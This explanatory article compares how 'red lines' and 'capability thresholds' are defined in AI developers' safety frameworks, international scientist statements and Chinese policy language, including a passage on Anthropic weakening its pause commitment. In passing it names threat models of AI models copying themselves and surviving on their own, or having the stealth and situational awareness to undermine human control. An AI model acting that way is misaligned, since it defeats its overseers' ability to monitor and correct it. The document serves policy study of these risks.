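# "Red lines" and "capability thresholds" in Chinese and international AI safety texts

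## What are red lines and capability thresholds?

Red lines and capability thresholds are limits that governments, scientists and companies set, or ask others to set, on the dangers of advanced AI. A red line is a limit that nobody may ever cross. The term is used by Chinese leaders, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and by groups of Chinese and Western scientists in joint statements. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer has said in advance that it will add protections or stop. This term appears mainly in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out how they test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. Both terms concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

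A company that has just trained an expensive model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that setting the limit beforehand leaves less room for that kind of reasoning. An early limit also allows time to prepare. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, points out that defences against weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks may need a long lead time before a model's release. Governments also have an interest in these limits because the harm would fall on the public. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with food and medicines, where the law does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety.

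### The basic terms

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold in general as a predefined point above which further protective measures become necessary. Thresholds differ in what they measure.

A risk threshold is defined by the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An equivalent for AI might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarises a meeting where experts from several industries gave the reasons: the systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past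 incidents, and a general-purpose model can do harm in too many ways to list. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

A capability threshold measures what a model can do. That is easier to test, but it is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to work out where capability thresholds should lie, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide whether to train or release a model. (Some laws also use compute thresholds, which measure the amount of calculation that went into training. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. It works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

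To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something severely harmful. Some are sets of exam-like questions. In others, called uplift studies, researchers compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who has access, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

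The definitions of capability thresholds and red lines differ in how they treat safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe a capability threshold as a level below which a developer may go ahead, and above which it may go ahead only with adequate safeguards. Schuett and colleagues define a red line by capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management.

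Not everyone keeps to this distinction, so a limit's name is a poor guide to how it works. Schuett and colleagues say in a note to their own definition that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses "red lines" for the thresholds in companies' own frameworks. Newman and colleagues list capability thresholds and red lines together as "related concepts". Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI once called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

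### Four things a limit can apply to

Much of the confusion arises because people draw red lines around different kinds of things. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors, distinguishes between uses and behaviours. Other texts draw lines around capabilities and outcomes.

- A human use. The limit binds the person who holds the tool. The EU's AI Act, for instance, restricts what people may do with AI-based video surveillance.
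- A model's behaviour. The limit concerns what the system does, whoever asked for it. Russell and his co-authors give the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even when this would help it with a legitimate request.
- A model's capability. Here the question is what the system could do if it, or somebody, tried. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) wrote that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses. A model could cross that line in a laboratory without having attacked anyone.
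- An outcome in the world. California's law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, in the summary by Jackson and colleagues, by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages.

Whether a red line forbids a use, a capability or an outcome matters because each requires different evidence. A court can establish after the fact that a forbidden use occurred. Testers look for a forbidden capability before release, but their tests may miss it. Applying a limit on outcomes requires estimating in advance how much a model would increase the chance of a disaster, which raises the same difficulties as risk thresholds.

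The two vocabularies don't divide neatly by object either, because "red line" can apply to any of the four. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern uses, while the international debate about red lines is largely about capabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines as "unacceptable outcomes". In the United States, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also starts from catastrophic outcomes but calls its limits thresholds.

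### Four questions to ask of any limit

Since the names do not settle how a limit works, it helps to put the same questions to every text:

1. To what does the limit apply?
2. What happens when a model reaches it?
3. Who sets it, and who enforces it?
4. Can safeguards make it permissible to go past it?

In a survey by Schuett and colleagues in September and October 2024, 166 experts rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that a company should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.23), and pause if it cannot add adequate ones (0.83). They also agreed that it should pause outright when a model crosses a red line (1.27). The questions about who should set the limits covered thresholds in general and did not separate red lines from capability thresholds. The experts rejected the idea that companies alone should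 set thresholds (−1.43), leaned against governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include both along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

The figures on safeguards and pauses are weaker evidence of a real difference between the terms than they appear, because the organisers gave participants the definitions before asking the questions. The definition of a red line included the words "regardless of mitigations", so an expert who accepted it had little reason to ask for more safeguards instead of a halt.

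### One case in two vocabularies

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a person with no training in biology through the making of a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' frameworks and finds slight variations on one capability threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies use different baselines for this comparison. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared the model's help with what was online in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, while OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021.

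The four questions then have fairly clear answers. The limit applies to a capability. Reaching it leads to further risk assessment or stronger safeguards. The company sets the threshold and judges whether the model has reached it. Safeguards can make release permissible if the model refuses dangerous requests and the company can show that the refusals withstand attempts to get round them.

The scientists at IDAIS started from a prohibition, writing in 2024 that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". They wanted governments to adopt shared rules and make access to world markets depend on them, and they said developers should have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the line. The group's first statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*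 (2023), gives the harshest consequence for crossing it, which is the immediate termination of the system and all its copies.

The wording does not settle whether safeguards count. On a natural reading, a model that could explain the relevant biology but reliably refuses to does not increase anyone's ability to design a weapon, so good safeguards keep it from crossing the red line. But if the red line applies to what the model could do with its safeguards removed, the same model has already crossed it. The answer to the fourth question therefore depends on the answer to the first. Developers can use safeguards to comply with a limit on a behaviour or an outcome, but not with a limit on a capability itself.

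The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework falls between these two treatments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one of the framework's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The framework also sets a yellow line before the red line as an early-warning indicator. Crossing the yellow line requires stronger safeguards, much as crossing a capability threshold does.

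The difference between a red line and a capability threshold is even smaller for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the release back. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. If no safeguard will last, a capability threshold that permits release only with adequate safeguards has much the same effect as a ban on release.

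Setting either a red line or a capability threshold for weapons advice requires measuring how much the advice helps the user, which is difficult. Russell and his co-authors concede in their World Economic Forum article that a ban on such advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum has the same problem defining "significant" and leaves its meaning to each developer's judgment.

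### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a kind of document that the research organisation METR had proposed, by the account in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- October 2023: the first IDAIS statement contained both terms, with registration for models above a "capability threshold" (能力阈值) and shutdown for any that cross "red lines" (红线).
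- Late 2023: OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) records.
- March 2024: IDAIS scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU declared that they would identify thresholds for severe risk.
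- December 2024: *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the yellow line, as a complement to policies like Anthropic's.
- July 2025: the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released their framework; in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) the laboratory reported that no model it tested had crossed a red line.
- July 2025: Chinese and international scientists called for red lines in the "Shanghai Consensus", which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* covers.
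- 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI required "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, in the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces.
- September 2025: campaigners, among them The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), with less of the "hard commitments" character of earlier versions, in the phrase of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the change.
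- July 2026: Anthropic brought version 3.4 of the policy into effect.
- July 2026: Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, set out the results of a scientific exchange with Chinese and Western members on its steering committee.
- November 2026: in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a largely Chinese writing group asked for "capability thresholds set in advance" where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.
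- November 2026: Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted the Shanghai red and yellow lines to open-weight models, in a chapter with the title "Risk Thresholds".

By the end of that list, Chinese authors are writing about thresholds and Western campaigners about red lines. The terms may always have been interchangeable, with writers choosing between them by habit and audience. Or writers may now use the same words but still disagree about whether to govern dangerous AI through prohibitions that public authorities enforce on everyone or through conditions that each developer manages for itself.

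## How does an if-then capability threshold work?

A capability threshold is the "if" part of a conditional promise. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer will have a certain safeguard in place, and if the safeguard isn't ready, the developer will wait until it is. These promises are usually called if-then commitments, a name from Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, a developer whose model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help.

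METR had set out the idea a year earlier under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophes. Both groups could accept such a policy because a developer has to slow down only if the dangerous capability appears.

Anthropic was the first to try this approach, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes its 2023 policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. The company sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", defined levels 2 and 3, and left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that a model reaching a threshold would give governments a reason to act. Competitors did copy it, and by December 2025 twelve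 companies had published frameworks, most of them after pledges at the Seoul summit. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

### From threat model to decision

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical.

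Before it sets a threshold, OpenAI works out a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. For the High biological threshold, the threat is that terrorists without state backing will use known agents more often and with more success. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets a threshold for a danger only if there is a plausible causal path to the harm, tests can track the danger, and the harm is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could bring it about with the tools of 2021. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

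A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to 2021 tools. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

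To find out how close a model is to a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would try to get round the refusals. It uses the best settings and add-on software available. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any one score, and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

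A developer also needs a safety margin, since testers can miss abilities that users later discover, and a model can improve between tests. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic at first tried to quantify the margin. Its 2023 policy called for new tests with every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) and for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed would still fall short of the threshold with six times the effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed should not have been able to reach the threshold before the next test.

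In October 2024, after a year, Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer and switched to informal estimates, on the grounds that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise number. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

If OpenAI's advisory group concludes that a model has reached High, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to the harm and choose a safeguard for each. They also set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach, so the promise contains a second threshold, for the strength of the defence. Staff might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, or that monitoring would catch an attacker in time. They might also limit access to people they have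 reason to trust. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights from theft, even during development.

The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. A model at High is released only if its safeguards are good enough. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest the framework comes to a red line, but it is still conditional, because development can resume once OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

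OpenAI also allows itself to lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

### What Anthropic changed in its promise to pause

Competition led Anthropic to a much larger change. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that since the first version this had meant pausing development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level,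 regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic itself plans to do at each threshold and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes about the industry recommendations in version 3.4 (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

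Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research plausibly caused.

- Anthropic is in the lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
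- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. It will then delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

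The effect is plainest for biological weapons. Anthropic still has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. When a model reaches it, the company will keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 safeguards, which include separate models, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers, and rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary skill. Anthropic will then extend the same protections to more kinds of use and share what it learns with policymakers. It recommends that the industry go further and secure such models against well-funded attackers. Neither biological threshold triggers a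 promise to delay, because that promise applies only to "highly capable" models, and only the threshold for automated research makes a model "highly capable".

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic adds that the thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models are out by the time such a study ends. One company may also be unable to put some of the protections for later levels in place alone. RAND, an American research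 organisation, describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments, and that some now think such promises from AI companies are worth nothing. Anthropic rewrote the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to keep it. That is different from breaking a promise in force, though this may not console anyone who had relied on it. The critics are still right about the substance, because Anthropic gave up the promise to pause in the case where a pause would hurt it most, with careless competitors close behind.

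### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in late 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was still the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was calling for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* in September. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

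The old framework is strictest at release, but a model that is good at hacking can do damage while the company is still training and testing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, therefore called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risk, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants.

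Google DeepMind already asks for safety cases. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and each is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching it (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic has moved in this direction too. It found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. At both companies, the "then" in the if-then commitment is becoming a requirement to persuade a reviewer.

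In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and concern "significant" rather than "severe" harm. It has set two. One is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other is for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm. (The new levels do not serve as warnings that a critical level is near. For that Google has separate "alert thresholds".)

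*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, supports the earlier step but criticizes the definitions as loose. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the boundary between them. Google also does not say who can block a release.

Meta works out scenarios that could lead to each catastrophic outcome in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and asks how much a model would contribute. In one scenario from the first version, which METR reproduces, small groups with low or moderate skills consistently carry out complex laboratory work. Meta set the thresholds in that version by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. In the second version, it asks whether the model would "substantially contribute". This covers more models, because a model can contribute substantially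 even when other tools would serve as well.

Meta also changed its wording on consequences. It used to say in its introduction that it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The matching sentence in version 2 omits those words and refers only to a table of measures. Elsewhere in version 2, though, Meta still makes both development and deployment of a model with such a risk conditional on safeguards it has tested.

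None of these companies needs an outsider's agreement before going ahead with a dangerous model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

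### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Some of these capability thresholds are already worded in terms of risk. Google's first level for weapons, for instance, refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Koessler and colleagues would like companies to explicitly derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. They consider a risk limit more principled than a capability threshold because it applies to the harm itself, and it also helps a company divide its safety effort sensibly between areas such as biology and hacking.

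An example with invented numbers shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a risk threshold. Suppose society will accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year that someone uses a certain model to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The model may then add at most 5 in 100,000 to each group's chance, because 20 × 5/100,000 = 1/1,000. That would raise each group's chance to 6 in 100,000, so the capability threshold lies where the model makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed. Testers can at least try to judge from uplift studies whether the model has that kind of effect.

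The same calculation includes safeguards. If they keep 18 of the 20 groups from getting any help, the model may add 50 in 100,000 to each of the other two groups' chances of success, so a far more capable model stays within the same limit. But the threshold also depends on the guess that 20 groups will try. If the true number is 200, and the safeguards stop none of them, the model may add only 0.5 in 100,000 to each group's chance. The capability threshold then falls from a sixfold increase in each group's chance to a 1.5-fold increase.

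Because these estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role in decisions only as the estimates improve. The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment about how much risk the public should have to bear, and they think regulators should ultimately make that judgment.

### Do the frameworks state how much risk is too much?

Hardly any of this calculation appears in the companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal by their colleague Siméon Campos and others, which adapts practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that proposal, a developer first states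 the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, strict enough to keep the remaining risk below that maximum.

Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close part of the gap by adopting practices their peers already use. But such a company would still have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, against 75% on governance, so the weakness in stating and measuring risk is industry-wide.

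There are reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, focused more on whether commitments were present than on how good they were, and acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate the 2026 revisions. But the finding on risk tolerance can be checked without relying on the scores. OpenAI quantifies the severity of the harm it wants to prevent but not the probability it would accept, and a risk threshold needs both. This gap could matter in court, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and it is hard to show that a company has violated a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

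Developers reply that they are still learning how to measure these systems, so thresholds have to change as evidence grows. The record partly supports this, since a company that kept its first thresholds would sometimes be guarding against the wrong thing. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level that had first worried the company, did not call for level 3 safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It has reworded the threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Flynn and colleagues likewise expect Google's framework to keep changing with new research and experience.

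That reply justifies dropping the sixfold buffer, which nobody knew how to measure. It is a weaker justification for dropping the promise to pause, which Anthropic gave up largely because of what competitors and governments were or were not doing. Ambiguous tests played a part, since weak evidence of danger persuaded few others to act. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic treated it that way in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 safeguards without being certain that a model needed them. Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks whose commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or simply lowered its standards unless it publishes its changes and its reasons, as Anthropic did.

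## What does "red line" mean in Chinese policy language?

In China, "red line", or hongxian (红线), is a routine term in domestic administration. The state has drawn red lines for farmland, nature conservation, water use and corporate debt. Some are fixed limits, while others resemble the capability thresholds of American AI companies, with numbers, warning levels and consequences that increase in steps. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether a Chinese text about AI calls for an absolute ban.

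### Red line, bottom line and threshold

A hongxian is a limit that people must not cross, usually one the state has set. A dixian (底线), or "bottom line", is the minimum that must hold whatever else people give up. It is closer to "the least we can accept" than to the English senses of a company's profit or the upshot of an argument. Xi Jinping has given officials a standing instruction to practise "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst case while working for the best.

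In principle, a red line limits what people may do, while a bottom line sets the minimum acceptable conditions. In practice the two overlap, because a minimum is also a limit that nobody may cross.

Yuzhi (阈值), "threshold", is a technical word for the value at which something changes, such as the voltage at which a nerve fires. It has no moral weight. Whoever sets a yuzhi still has to specify what people should do when something reaches it.

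English translations also use "threshold" for menkan (门槛), literally a doorsill and figuratively a barrier to entry. The official English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, lists ways that AI can "lower the threshold for cyberattacks", meaning make them easier. A search for "threshold" in the English versions of Chinese policy documents will turn up several passages like this that have nothing to do with limits on AI.

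A threshold can also be a tool for protecting a bottom line. Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, sets out how to design a safety bottom line that would prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, proposes several tools for prevention, including safety thresholds (安全阈值), planning for the worst case, and spare capacity in case something fails.

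### The farmland red line

The best-known Chinese red line requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of farmland so that it can feed itself. Premier Wen Jiabao told the national legislature in 2007 that China had to hold this line, and his successors have kept the number.

The line applies to an outcome, the national total of farmland, rather than to any particular field. A local government may build on farmland if it arranges for an equal area of new farmland elsewhere, but the total may never fall below the minimum. A familiar weakness of the rule is that local governments have sometimes built on good land and replaced it with poor land. Area is easy to measure but is only a stand-in for the ability to grow food, much as a model's capability is only a stand-in for risk.

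### The "three red lines" for property developers

In August 2020 China's central bank and its housing ministry met twelve large property developers to discuss new rules on borrowing. Developers had built up huge debts, and the government feared that a collapse would spread to banks and home buyers. The new rules, whose details reached the public through the press, soon became known as the "three red lines" (三条红线). Each was a limit on a financial ratio:

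- Liabilities could be no more than 70% of assets, after subtracting from both the money that buyers had paid in advance for unfinished homes.
- Net debt, meaning interest-bearing debt minus cash, could be no more than 100% of equity.
- Cash had to be at least equal to short-term debt.

Regulators sorted developers into four colour tiers by how many lines each had crossed, and each tier had a cap on how fast a developer's interest-bearing debt could grow.

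| Lines crossed | Tier | Maximum growth in interest-bearing debt per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Green | 15% |
| One | Yellow | 10% |
| Two | Orange | 5% |
| Three | Red | 0% |

A hypothetical developer has assets of 1,000 billion yuan and liabilities of 840 billion, so its equity is 160 billion. The liabilities include 200 billion that buyers have paid in advance and 300 billion of interest-bearing debt, of which 80 billion is due within a year. The company holds 100 billion in cash.

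Without the advance payments, the company has liabilities of 640 billion yuan and assets of 800 billion, a ratio of 80%, so it has crossed the first line. Its net debt is 200 billion, or 125% of its equity, so it has also crossed the second. Its cash is 1.25 times its short-term debt, so it has not crossed the third. Crossing two lines puts the company in the orange tier, so it may add at most 15 billion yuan of debt over the year.

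Now suppose the company sells buildings at their book value of 40 billion yuan and uses the money to repay long-term loans. Its net debt falls to 160 billion, exactly 100% of equity, so it is back within the second line. It is still over the first line, at about 79%. It moves up to the yellow tier and may increase its remaining debt of 260 billion by 10%, or 26 billion.

Although they are called red lines, these limits work as graded numerical thresholds. Regulators chose the measures in advance and attached a consequence to each level, and a company could return to the permitted side of a line by improving its finances. Even a developer that had crossed all three could keep building and selling homes, as long as it didn't add to its debt. The main difference from the AI companies' frameworks is that the state set the limits and could enforce them through the banks.

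The lines were also less permanent than their name suggests. Some developers moved borrowing off their books to look healthier. Evergrande, one of the largest, had crossed all three lines and defaulted in 2021, and many other developers defaulted after it. Regulators then eased the pressure on the industry. So a Chinese red line can be a number that officials adjust when enforcing it does too much economic damage.

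### Red lines in diplomacy

In English, "red line" is best known from diplomacy, where it usually means an ultimatum in which one government warns another that a certain act will have serious consequences. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line for the United States. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin. Obama had prepared a military strike but instead accepted a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Critics still cite the episode as proof that failing to enforce a red line damages the government that drew it.

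Chinese leaders use hongxian in this sense too. In November 2022 Xi told President Joe Biden that Taiwan was the first red line that must not be crossed in US-China relations. An ultimatum like this differs from an administrative limit mainly in who it is addressed to. A government can inspect the records of its own developers or provinces and punish them for crossing a line, but it has to rely on a threat when the line is meant for another great power.

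An AI red line could be a domestic rule or an international agreement. If the Chinese government drew one for Chinese companies, it could use the tools it used on property developers, including tiers and partial penalties. If it agreed on one with the United States, neither government could order the other to comply. A speaker who calls for "a red line" without saying whom it would bind could mean either.

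### What Chinese leaders have said about AI

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang said that AI development should have a red line that must not be crossed, and that humans must control machines rather than the other way round. He did not specify which capability, use or numerical threshold would mark that line. His second point suggests he had loss of human control in mind, but "control" can cover anything from an off switch to a ban on certain research.

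A year later, also in Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison presents safety as a condition for going faster, which fits the government's usual formula of giving equal weight to development and security, but it does not specify a limit either.

At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. He has also endorsed a specific limit. In November 2024, he and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement described this as a need to maintain human control, not as a red line.

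Li's remark shows that the idea of an AI red line is acceptable at the top of the Chinese government. Scientists and campaigners who want to propose specific lines can therefore present them as the details of something the premier has already asked for. The remark does not show that the government has decided where any line should be.

### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

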